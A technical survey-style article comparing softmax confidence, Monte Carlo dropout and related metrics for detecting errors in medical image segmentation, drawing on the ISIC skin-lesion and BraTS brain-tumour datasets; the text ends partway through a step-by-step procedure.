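# Detecting errors in medical image segmentation with softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and aleatoric uncertainty

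## What it means to flag an error in a segmentation

Medical image segmentation assigns a class, such as lesion or background, to every pixel of an image. Here, "pixel" includes voxels, the small cubes that make up a 3D scan. The map of labels, called a mask, lets clinicians measure a tumour, plan radiotherapy or follow a disease from one scan to the next. Neural networks now draw masks well enough to change people's role. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) observe in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* that people increasingly review masks instead of redrawing them. But inspecting every pixel of every image would take up much of the time that automation saves.

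Misclassification detection is meant to guide that inspection. A method assigns each prediction an uncertainty score, and it works to the extent that wrong predictions score higher than correct ones. The score can come from the class probabilities the network already computes (softmax confidence), from repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or from an estimate of the noise in the image and its labels (aleatoric uncertainty).

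### From image to mask

Medical segmentation still largely follows the design described in *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015). According to *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, the winners of recent brain-tumour challenges have mostly adapted nnU-Net, a U-Net pipeline that configures itself for each dataset.

The network has a contracting half followed by an expanding half. Each contracting step applies two layers of 3×3 filters, then keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 block. The resolution halves and the number of feature channels doubles at each step, so after a few steps each cell of a coarse grid summarises a wide area of the image. Each expanding step doubles the resolution and joins the result to the feature map from the same depth of the contracting half, which combines precise positions with wider context. A final layer of 1×1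 filters turns the 64 features at each pixel into one number per class.

These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Here aₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. A pixel with a logit of 2.0 for lesion and 0.5 for background gets a lesion probability of 0.82. During training, the cross-entropy loss at each pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability of the reference class, so training pushes that probability towards 1.

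To make the mask, software picks the most probable class at each pixel, which with two classes means a threshold of 0.5. The mask therefore loses the warning that a probability near 0.5 would give. In the file format of the ISIC skin-lesion challenge, lesion pixels have the value 255 and background pixels 0, so a pixel with lesion probability 0.51 gets the same value as one with 0.99. *QU-BraTS* (Mehta, Filos and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of uncertainty information among the reasons why segmentation networks are seldom used in clinics.

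Keeping the probabilities only partly solves the problem. They have to sum to 1, so the network has no output for "unlike anything in the training images". The loss is also computed only on training images, so it does not directly constrain the probabilities at pixels the network later gets wrong. Paul and colleagues point out that a missed lobe of a lesion, or a spurious detection, can come with low uncertainty. Confident mistakes like these are hard to detect for every method that scores errors.

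Researchers divide uncertainty about a prediction into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and more training data should reduce it. According to Mehta and colleagues, it would fall to zero with unlimited data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image or its labels, such as a lesion edge that fades into the skin. More data of the same kind does not remove it.

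### Comparing a mask with a reference

An error is a pixel where the network's label differs from a reference, usually a mask that an expert drew. A false positive is a background pixel that the network labels as lesion, and a false negative is a lesion pixel that it labels as background. In most studies of misclassification detection, each counts as one error. In the clinic there is no reference, so errors have to be estimated from a score instead.

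Two measures of overlap grade the mask as a whole. If A is the predicted region and B the reference region, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) and Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where the bars count pixels. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions), and for a single image they carry the same information, because Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice). A Jaccard of 0.65 corresponds to a Dice of 0.79, so a reader has to check which of the two a paper reports before comparing numbers.

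Both measures count agreement on the lesion and leave out background that the network labelled correctly. That makes them fairer than plain accuracy when the lesion is small, but the same number of missed pixels lowers the score more on a small structure than on a large one. If the network misses 100 pixels and makes no other mistake, the Dice is 0.95 on a region of 1,000 pixels and 0.67 on a region of 200. Neither measure depends on where the missed pixels lie, so a slightly tight outline and a hole in the middle of a tumour can get the same score.

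### Pixels, objects and whole images

In *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, Jungo and Reyes (2019) distinguish three levels at which uncertainty is useful. The levels differ in who acts on the warning.

A pixel-level map shows the person correcting a mask, whether a clinician or an annotator preparing training data, where to look. Most errors lie in thin bands along the predicted outline, where a careful reviewer would look anyway. Errors far from the outline are rarer and easier to overlook, and a single warning threshold can miss many of them. Paul and colleagues trained a separate network to predict errors and set one threshold to keep the average share of missed errors within a target. The warnings met the target but missed, on average, 31.8% of the errors away from the outline on skin-lesion images and 36.4% on breast ultrasound.

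Errors in whole objects matter when a diagnosis depends on a count. In multiple sclerosis, for example, a neurologist wants to know both the number and the size of the lesions in a brain scan. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (Molchanova, Raina and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes errors in single voxels, which distort a lesion's outline, from errors in whole lesions, which make the lesion count wrong. An uncertainty score for each lesion lets software drop doubtful detections or pass them to a human reader. The choice of voxel-level measure may matter less when scoring whole lesions. In *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (2018), different uncertainty measures kept different voxels, but they tended to rank the lesions in the same order once the voxel values within each detected lesion were combined.

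Object scores, however, cannot flag a lesion that the network missed entirely, because there is no predicted region to score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of anatomical segmentation across CT and MRI, excludes missed structures from its failure-detection results for this reason. Results on the detected objects can therefore be good even when the network has missed many others.

Failure detection assesses the whole image to decide whether to accept the segmentation. It is used by people who process many scans, such as a research group measuring tumour volumes in thousands of patients or a department that can send only some cases to an expert. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, argue that this level is often the most relevant in practice, since an error anywhere in the image forces a decision about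 whether to keep the whole prediction for later analysis. Pixel scores can still inform that decision, but someone has to choose how to combine them into one number.

What counts as a failed image is partly a convention. In *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*, Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) set the threshold at a Jaccard of 0.65. Earlier work had compared three experts on 100 skin images and found average Jaccard values between them of 0.743, 0.754 and 0.861. The organisers rounded the lowest value to 0.75 and subtracted 0.10, roughly the spread among the three values, so that a mask below the threshold would be worse than ordinary disagreement between experts. *IMPACT-Seg* instead defines failure as a Dice below 0.7 for each structure. Zenk and colleagues set no threshold and treat 1 − Dice as a continuous measure of how bad a segmentation is.

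### The ISIC and BraTS datasets

Research on these methods often uses two public datasets. One comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which collects dermoscopy images, magnified photographs of skin with the surface reflection removed. Its 2017 challenge supplied 2,000 images for training, 150 for validation and 600 for testing, each with a lesion boundary that an expert had traced by hand. The task has two classes, lesion and background, and the lesion often fills much of the image.

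The results of that challenge show why per-pixel accuracy is a poor guide to how well whole images are segmented. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the winning entry labelled 93.4% of pixels correctly and reached an average Jaccard of 0.765, close to the 0.786 measured between human experts on a subset of the previous year's images. But its Jaccard was 0.6 or less on 91 of the 600 test images, and 0.7 or less on 156. With 6.6% of pixels wrong, the entry therefore failed on between 15% and 26% of images, depending on the threshold for failure.

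Failures were less common a year later, but the five best entries in the 2018 challenge still failed on 7.9% to 9.3% of test images under the 0.65 rule, and most entries failed on more than 10%. The same five entries failed on 19.5% to 31% of images of seborrheic keratoses, a common benign growth, compared with 5% to 7% of images of ordinary moles. Studies often use the 2018 images instead of the 2017 ones, but *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) warns that the ISIC challenge datasets overlap, so results from different years are not fully independent tests.

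The Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), which began in 2012, provides MRI scans of gliomas, the most common malignant tumours that start in the brain. Each patient has four scans, made with different MRI settings that bring out different tissues. The organisers align the scans, resample them to voxels of 1 mm on each side and remove the skull from the images. One to four raters segmented each case, and experienced neuroradiologists then approved the result (Bakas, Reyes and colleagues, 2018, *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation, Progression Assessment*). The labels combine into three nested regions: the active or enhancing tumour; the tumour core, which adds dead and non-enhancing tissue; and the whole tumour, which adds the surrounding swelling.

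The 2018 edition comprised 285 training, 66 validation and 191 test cases. Studies of uncertainty tend to use the 285 labelled training cases. *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes, 2020) split them into 100 for training, 25 for validation and 160 for testing. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) describes 2,877 cases in the 2025 edition, which also covers patients after treatment and adds a label for the cavity left by surgery. Numbers from different editions are therefore hard to compare.

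In BraTS, too, good typical results mask failures. Among the 54 highest-ranked of 63 teams in 2018, the median Dice for the active tumour was between 0.74 and 0.85, while the mean was between 0.61 and 0.77 because a few very poor segmentations lowered it.

The two datasets differ in a way that affects almost every measure of uncertainty. A BraTS scan holds about nine million voxels, and Mehta and colleagues put the share of healthy background in the brain-tumour task at 99.9%. Nearly all of this background is easy to label. The reference segmentations are imperfect in both datasets. Bakas and colleagues noticed slightly different annotation styles among the raters and describe high uncertainty among specialists about where a glioma ends, so a second expert might have agreed with the network's label for some of the "errors" along a tumour's edge.

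### How to measure error detection

For example, a network might mislabel 400 of the 10,000 pixels in an image. An uncertainty method might flag 500 pixels, 200 of which are mislabeled.

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are wrong, 200/500 = 0.40. Recall is the share of wrong pixels that the method flagged, 200/400 = 0.50. The false positive rate is the share of correct pixels that it flagged, 300/9,600 = 3.1%. A reviewer who checked every flagged pixel would find half of the errors, and three fifths of the pixels they checked would be correct.

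The uncertainty-error overlap combines the first two figures into one. It is the Dice overlap between the flagged pixels U and the wrong pixels E, 2|U ∩ E| / (|U| + |E|), which here gives 400/900 = 0.44. It is high when the flags cover the errors and little else. Correct pixels without a flag do not enter the formula, so a large, easy background cannot inflate the value. A drawback is that it needs a threshold to turn scores into flags. Jungo and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on their validation patients and kept the best one for each method. The overlap also doesn't distinguish an error that scored just above the threshold from one that scored far above it.

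AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct pixel. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring a set of non-negative scores would leave it unchanged.

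AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. If the example had 90,000 more background pixels, all correctly labelled and unflagged, the false positive rate would drop from 3.1% to 0.3%, and the AUROC would tend to rise because the new pixels are easy to rank below the errors. The reviewer would still have 500 flags to check, 300 of them useless. The empty regions of a brain scan may therefore contribute a lot to a high AUROC.

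The area under the precision-recall curve avoids much of this problem because neither precision nor recall counts the unflagged background. It is higher when a method places errors at the top of the ranking. However, its chance level equals the error rate, which was 0.04 in the example before the extra background was added, so a value of 0.30 can be respectable on one dataset and poor on another. Values are comparable only between datasets with similar error rates.

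Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns a different property, whether the stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right. Among pixels with 70% confidence, 70% should have the correct label. To compute it, one sorts the pixels into bins by confidence and takes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |cₘ − aₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of pixels in bin m, N the total number, cₘ the average confidence in the bin and aₘ the share of correct labels. Zero is best. ECE rewards honest probabilities and says nothing about whether the errors stand out. In the example 96% of pixels are correct, so a network with a confidence of 0.96 at every single pixel would have an ECE of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and it could not point to one mistake.

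Background distorts ECE as well. With the same kind of network and plain softmax probabilities, Jungo and Reyes measured an average ECE of 0.9% on BraTS and 7.3% on ISIC, and they attribute the lower figure to the larger background in the brain scans. Pooling patients also hides miscalibration in individual patients. For the whole-tumour region, Jungo and colleagues found good calibration over the entire test set, but only because underconfidence in 39% of patients and overconfidence in 25% cancelled out. Mehta and colleagues note that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant after training, can bring an ordinary network and a probabilistic one to the same calibration, so a low ECE does not require a better source of uncertainty.

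AUROC applies to whole images in the same way, with failed and successful segmentations in place of wrong and correct pixels. This requires a cutoff between failure and success. AUROC doesn't measure how good the segmentations are, so a network that fails on half of its images can have a higher AUROC than one that fails on a tenth.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) takes both into account. Each image has a risk, for instance 1 − Dice, and a confidence score. At a given confidence threshold, coverage is the fraction of images accepted, and selective risk is their average risk. AURC averages the selective risk as the threshold varies, so lower is better. Random confidence scores give an AURC equal to the average risk over all images.

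Zenk and colleagues use a small example to show why the size of an error should count. Four images have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, and a perfect method ranks them in that order. Swapping the last two does little harm because both segmentations are about equally bad, but swapping the first two gives the highest confidence to a poor segmentation. Rank correlation drops to 0.8 in either case. The AURC, which averages the selective risk over the four possible coverages, is 0.335 for the perfect order, 0.336 after swapping the last two and 0.435 after swapping the first two.

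AURC combines the quality of the warnings with the quality of the masks, so a lower value may come from an improvement in either. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of networks both change the masks. Zenk and colleagues therefore ask that comparisons between confidence scores use the same underlying segmentation model wherever possible.

Because the measures have such different properties, they can rank methods differently. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) compared plain probabilities with test-time augmentation, which scores a pixel by how much its prediction varies across flipped or rotated copies of the image. In four of the nine combinations of dataset and network tested, AUROC ranked the two methods differently from the share of errors that a reviewer would catch by checking the most uncertain 20% of pixels.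 ECE had no positive correlation with AUROC.

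## The case for the plain softmax score

The softmax probability takes the least computation of any uncertainty score because the segmentation network already produces it. Using it requires no retraining or second pass over the image. Its supporters add that methods requiring more computation often detect errors no better. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) supports the practical argument, noting that most alternatives need a special architecture or several trained networks, which limits their use in ordinary medical image analysis.

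A single pass also produces masks about as accurate as those from Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. In 126 brain-tumour patients, *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) measured a Dice difference of less than 0.01 between an ordinary pass and the averaged MC dropout passes for every tumour region, including the enhancing tumour.

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on classifiers of images, text and speech. They sorted a classifier's test examples into right and wrong answers, took the highest class probability of each as its confidence, and computed the AUROC. Some of their results were:

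| Task | Classes | Wrong answers | AUROC | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 45 | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |

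The last task is the closest to segmentation, because the network labels every word of a sentence much as a segmentation network labels every pixel. The results are weaker when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which for errors on the digits was 0.48, far above the chance level of 0.017 but well below a perfect score of 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that wrong answers tend to have lower softmax probabilities than right ones, which is enough to rank them. They accepted that the probability is misleading when read on its own. In the last column, wrong answers on the digits have an average confidence of 86%. The same network gave random noise a confidence of 91%.

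They presented the score as a baseline for others to beat, and on some tasks they beat it themselves by adding a network component that reconstructed the input. The score has stayed in use longer than most baselines do. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to surpass, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on biomedical segmentation, calls it widely used.

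### Maximum probability, entropy and margin

Papers turn the softmax output into an uncertainty score in three common ways. If pₖ is the probability of class k, and p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, then

- maximum probability gives 1 − p₍₁₎,
- entropy gives −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,
- margin gives 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎).

With two classes these are the same score on different scales. Let p be the probability of lesion and d = |p − 0.5| its distance from the threshold. The larger probability is 0.5 + d and the smaller is 0.5 − d, so the three scores become

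- 0.5 − d,
- −(0.5 + d) ln(0.5 + d) − (0.5 − d) ln(0.5 − d),
- 1 − 2d.

The first and third fall as d grows. So does the entropy, because its derivative with respect to d is ln[(0.5 − d)/(0.5 + d)], which is negative for every d above 0. All three therefore put the pixels in the same order and have the same AUROC, precision-recall curve and risk-coverage curve over pixels. For a single pass on skin lesions, "softmax confidence" and "softmax entropy" are the same method, and if a paper reports different AUROCs for them, the difference comes from rounding or a mistake.

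Maximum probability and entropy are no longer equivalent when the scores are averaged over an image. Suppose one image has two pixels with lesion probabilities of 0.5 and 1, and another has two pixels at 0.78. The first image is more uncertain when the score is one minus the maximum probability, with an average of 0.25 against 0.22, but the second is more uncertain when the score is entropy, with an average of 0.53 against 0.35.

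With three or more classes, maximum probability, margin and entropy can rank pixels differently. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but the first is more uncertain by margin and the second by entropy. The choice between margin and entropy can matter in practice. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) averaged both scores over each region that a network predicted in street scenes. The correlation between the average score and the region's overlap with the reference was −0.85 for margin and −0.70 for entropy.

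Rottmann and colleagues also showed that a single average does not use all the information in the softmax output. To find predicted regions that did not touch the reference at all, they fitted a logistic regression using each region's size, its class probabilities, and its average entropy and margin, computed separately for the edge and the interior. On slices from BraTS 2017, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for average entropy alone. The method leaves the segmentation network unchanged, but the regression needs labelled regions for training.

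### Overconfidence and ranking

The main objection to the softmax score is that modern networks are overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%.

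They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further only by raising the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes. In one training run, this continued long after it had stopped improving the probabilities on new images. The test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on the test images rose.

Defenders of the softmax score reply that finding errors only requires wrong pixels to have lower confidence than correct ones. If every correct pixel had a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.90, the network would be badly overconfident about its mistakes, but the AUROC for detecting them would be a perfect 1.

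Temperature scaling makes the separation between calibration and ranking exact. Software chooses its constant divisor, T, by minimising the cross-entropy on validation images. In a two-class network the lesion probability depends only on the difference z between the two logits:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. Pixels with z of 1, 2 and 4 have probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 at T = 1, and 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88 at T = 2. The distance from 0.5 grows with |z|/T, so dividing every z by the same positive T keeps the pixels in the same order by that distance. This changes the ECE but not the mask or the AUROC. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% on a two-class task, judging the sentiment of film reviews.

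Networks can also be underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) found slight underconfidence in a classifier of brain-tumour scans and links it to label smoothing, a training technique that sets the target for the true class below 1. Temperature scaling reduced the classifier's ECE from about 7% to 2%.

But temperature scaling does not change how a two-class network ranks pixels by confidence. If a wrong pixel has a logit difference of 6 and a correct one has 3, no temperature will put the wrong one first in the queue for review. "Overconfidence" can mean that all the probabilities are too high, which is easy to repair and does not affect the ranking, or that particular errors are more confident than many correct pixels, which rescaling cannot fix.

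With three classes, temperature can change how pixels rank by confidence. Suppose one pixel has logits (1, 0, −10) and another has (1.8, 0, 0). At T = 1 the second has the higher confidence, 0.75 against 0.73, but at T = 2 the first does, 0.62 against 0.55. The ranking can also change when several networks or passes are averaged after scaling, even with two classes.

In practice, very high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, which creates ties between pixels with different logits. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that this rounding lowered the AUROC of one highly accurate image classifier from 0.95 to 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision. The effect on their smaller convolutional networks was marginal at 32 bits and larger at 16. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling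 before the softmax. For a two-class segmentation network, ranking pixels directly by |z| also avoids the problem.

### How the training loss changes the score

The loss partly determines how close the probabilities come to 0 and 1. Suppose a fraction m of experts would label an edge pixel as lesion. If the network outputs c, its expected cross-entropy is −m ln c − (1 − m) ln(1 − c), which is smallest when c = m. A pixel that 60% of experts would call lesion should therefore get 0.6, so the score reflects ambiguity in the image.

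Many medical networks train on the Dice loss instead, alone or together with cross-entropy, because it copes better with small structures on a large background. It is 1 minus a version of Dice that accepts probabilities:

1 − 2 Σᵢ cᵢmᵢ / (Σᵢ cᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ),

where i runs over the pixels. Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice*, proved that the best possible output under this loss is 0 or 1 almost everywhere. Raising the output at one pixel by a small amount δ adds 2mδ to the numerator of the fraction and δ to the denominator, so the fraction rises whenever 2m is greater than its current value. It therefore pays to push a pixel all the way to 1 if m exceeds half the best achievable Dice, and all the way to 0 if m falls short of it.

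If the best achievable Dice is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.4. A pixel that 45% of experts would call lesion then gets the same output as one that 99% would call lesion. The score from a perfectly trained network of this kind would therefore carry almost no information about errors. Real networks only approach this limit because the softmax function cannot output exactly 0 or 1, and the order of their values near 0 and 1 may still be useful.

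In *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-off by training a small U-Net 100 times with each loss on MRI scans of brain tumours, hearts and prostates. The Dice loss gave better masks on all three, but a worse cross-entropy on test images. For the prostate, the Dice loss gave an average Dice of 0.88 and a test cross-entropy of 0.74, compared with 0.83 and 0.40 for the cross-entropy loss.

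The Brier score, another measure of the probabilities, was better with the Dice loss on the prostate, at 0.11 against 0.25 (lower is better). It averages the squared difference between probability and label, so the penalty for one wrong pixel is limited, whereas under cross-entropy it is not. The two results would be consistent with a network that makes fewer mistakes but is more confident in them.

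There is less evidence on ranking, and it suggests a smaller effect. In *Give me (un)certainty*, Hoebel, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CT scans of the liver and compared each scan's average entropy over the predicted region with its Dice score. For liver tumours, the rank correlation was −0.79 after cross-entropy training and −0.76 after Dice training. For the whole liver, using the larger of two patch sizes, it was −0.69 and −0.64, respectively. The entropies came from ten passes of MC dropout, so they are only indirect evidence about the plain softmax score.

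Both studies also used class-weighted cross-entropy. Weighting lesion pixels w times as heavily as background adds ln w to the ideal logit difference. Unlike a temperature, an added constant changes which pixels lie closest to 0.5, so it can alter both the mask and the ranking. The studies therefore don't show what results unweighted cross-entropy would have given.

### Support from recent benchmarks

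Jaeger and colleagues made the best-known recent case for the softmax score. They compared it with methods from several fields that had rarely been tested together, using ordinary test images, corrupted images and new kinds of images. None of the methods consistently beat the softmax baseline across these tests.

However, the baseline in that sentence covers both the maximum probability from one pass and the maximum probability after averaging 50 passes of MC dropout. With convolutional networks, the averaged version had the lower AURC on all six ordinary test sets, including 0.053 against 0.062 on photographs of wild animals. AURC also improves with accuracy, so part of the gain may come from better predictions. The study is stronger evidence for using maximum probability as the score than for using only one pass.

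Its one pathology dataset shows why consistency matters. A method that trains the network to abstain on doubtful cases had an AURC of 0.004 on ordinary test images, better than the 0.010 of plain softmax. On images that differed from the training data, softmax did better, with 0.143 against 0.218. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and Glocker (2022) also found that none of the advanced scores they tested on six medical datasets consistently beat softmax. They add that better calibration did not necessarily make errors easier to find.

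Those studies classify whole images. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, tested segmentation, and their results are less favourable. They used real driving scenes from Cityscapes and simulated ones from VIPER, with three backbones (the part of a network that extracts features from the image). They ran 39 configurations on these datasets and backbones. One was a deterministic network, and the other 38 collected several predictions through MC dropout, altered copies of the image, earlier video frames or combinations of these.

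The deterministic network compared best with the sampling methods at failure detection in panoptic segmentation, where it often matched or beat them. Panoptic segmentation separates individual objects, such as two adjacent cars, as well as classes. In semantic segmentation, which only assigns each pixel a class, predictions on flipped or rescaled copies of the image usually did better. Sampling also improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar objects by double-digit percentages under many conditions. But the results ranged from gains of around 75% over the deterministic network to losses of around 100%, depending on the dataset and backbone.

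Running time was roughly proportional to the number of predictions per image. A pass through a validation set took a few minutes with the deterministic network and up to several hours with many samples per image. Smith and Ferrie suggest deploying the deterministic network first where the stakes are low.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to medicine. The medical tasks here are semantic segmentation, where the deterministic network did less well. The failure scores in *U-SEG* grade whole images, so they are weak evidence of how well a method finds a wrong pixel along a lesion's edge. The deterministic results also use whichever of several scores worked best, which was not always maximum probability. Street scenes have more classes and mostly clearer edges than images of skin lesions, and Smith and Ferrie did not study disagreement between annotators. They expect their findings to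 generalise, but found no datasets outside driving that met their requirements, which included labels for individual objects and preceding video frames. The sensitivity to dataset and backbone is the result most likely to transfer, so a hospital would have to test on its own images whether extra passes are worth the time.

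## The case for Monte Carlo dropout

A softmax score comes from a network with one set of weights. Training could have ended with other weights that fit the labelled images about as well, and some of the resulting networks would label a doubtful pixel differently. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout samples such alternative networks with little computation. Its supporters expect disagreement among them to reveal errors that a single network makes with high confidence.

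### Dropout and the Bayesian argument

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. In each training step, it sets each feature in a layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, so the network cannot rely on any one combination of features. It divides the remaining features by 1 − p to keep their expected total the same. In a convolutional network, dropout can remove single positions in a feature map or the whole map. It is normally off at test time, so the network makes one deterministic prediction.

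Setting a feature to zero has the same effect as zeroing every weight that multiplies it. Each random pattern of zeroed features, or mask, therefore defines a slightly different network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave this family of networks a statistical interpretation in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

Bayesian inference begins with a prior distribution over the weights ω. The training images X and labels Y turn it into a posterior distribution p(ω | X, Y), which favours weights that explain the labels. The prediction y for a new image x is then an average over all possible weights:

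p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and brings q as close to the posterior as it can. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising that divergence amounts to minimising

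−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)).

The first term is small when weights drawn from q explain the labels. The second is small when q stays near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose the q that dropout produces, in which each weight matrix has random columns set to zero. Drawing one mask per training example turns the first term into the ordinary training loss with dropout. The second term becomes approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as weight decay, which many networks are already trained with. By this argument, anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already fitting q, and averaging predictions over random masks at test time approximates the integral.

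The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. It also ties the weight decay λ to the prior and the amount of data. For classification, the relation is λ = (1 − p)l²/2N, where N is the number of training examples and l is a constant describing the prior, so doubling the data should halve the decay. Few segmentation networks meet both conditions. Gal and Ghahramani's own image classifier had dropout only near the end of the network, as was usual at the time.

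They tested that classifier by rotating a handwritten 1 in twelve steps and making 100 random passes for each image. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. In the middle of the sequence, the softmax probability of the predicted class could vary between passes from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A single pass might have predicted 5 with high confidence, and only the other passes would have shown that the prediction was unstable.

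### Objections to the Bayesian argument

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but a fixed dropout rate does not guarantee this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over examples, so copying them all equally changes neither the loss nor the best weights, and the random masks also stay the same. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because each copy counts as further evidence. Osband and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, since real new images differ from the old ones and do change the weights.

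The mathematics of a single layer shows where the problem comes from. If the output is a sum of features hᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢ, dropout gives it a variance of

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ (wᵢhᵢ)².

In the formula, the variance depends on the dropout rate and on the size of the quantities being added. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) likewise reports that the uncertainty depends on the dropout rate and on the value the network is estimating. The number of training examples is not in the formula, so it can affect the variance only through the weights and features that training produces.

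In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), a medical-imaging group, objected to the shape of the distribution that MC dropout produces. They fitted a curve with ten weights, for which dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, each giving one possible function. None of these was the true function, so MC dropout gave it zero probability, while approximations based on normal distributions gave it a positive density. The true posterior in this example has one peak, so the many separate peaks of the dropout distribution came from the masks, not the data.

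In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found a related fault in the original derivation, which Ghahramani had co-written. The dropout distribution puts all its probability on a set of weights to which the true posterior gives zero probability, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is undefined. They proposed a different measure of closeness to avoid this problem, and showed that the workarounds in the earlier theory lead to it as a limiting case.

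These objections are good reasons not to treat the spread across dropout passes as a true posterior. They matter less for finding errors, which depends only on how the pixels rank by uncertainty. Le Folgoc and colleagues test whether a method gives the true function some probability, and any finite set of networks would fail that test, including the single network behind a softmax score.

A more practical worry is that predictions for unfamiliar images may not spread widely. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to extend the curve beyond the data. The uncertainty grew with distance from the data in networks with ReLU activations, but stayed bounded in those with tanh activations. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that MC dropout had consistent difficulty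 detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### From random passes to an uncertainty map

For a segmentation network, the procedure is:

1. Train the network with dropout in the chosen layers.
2. At test time, leave dropout on and set all other layers to their usual test mode.
3. Pass the image through the network T times with new random masks. Pass t gives each pixel a probability pₜ(c) for class c.
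4. Average the passes: p̄(c) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c).
5. Give each pixel the class with the highest average probability.
6. Reduce the T predictions at each pixel to one uncertainty value. Together these values form the uncertainty map.

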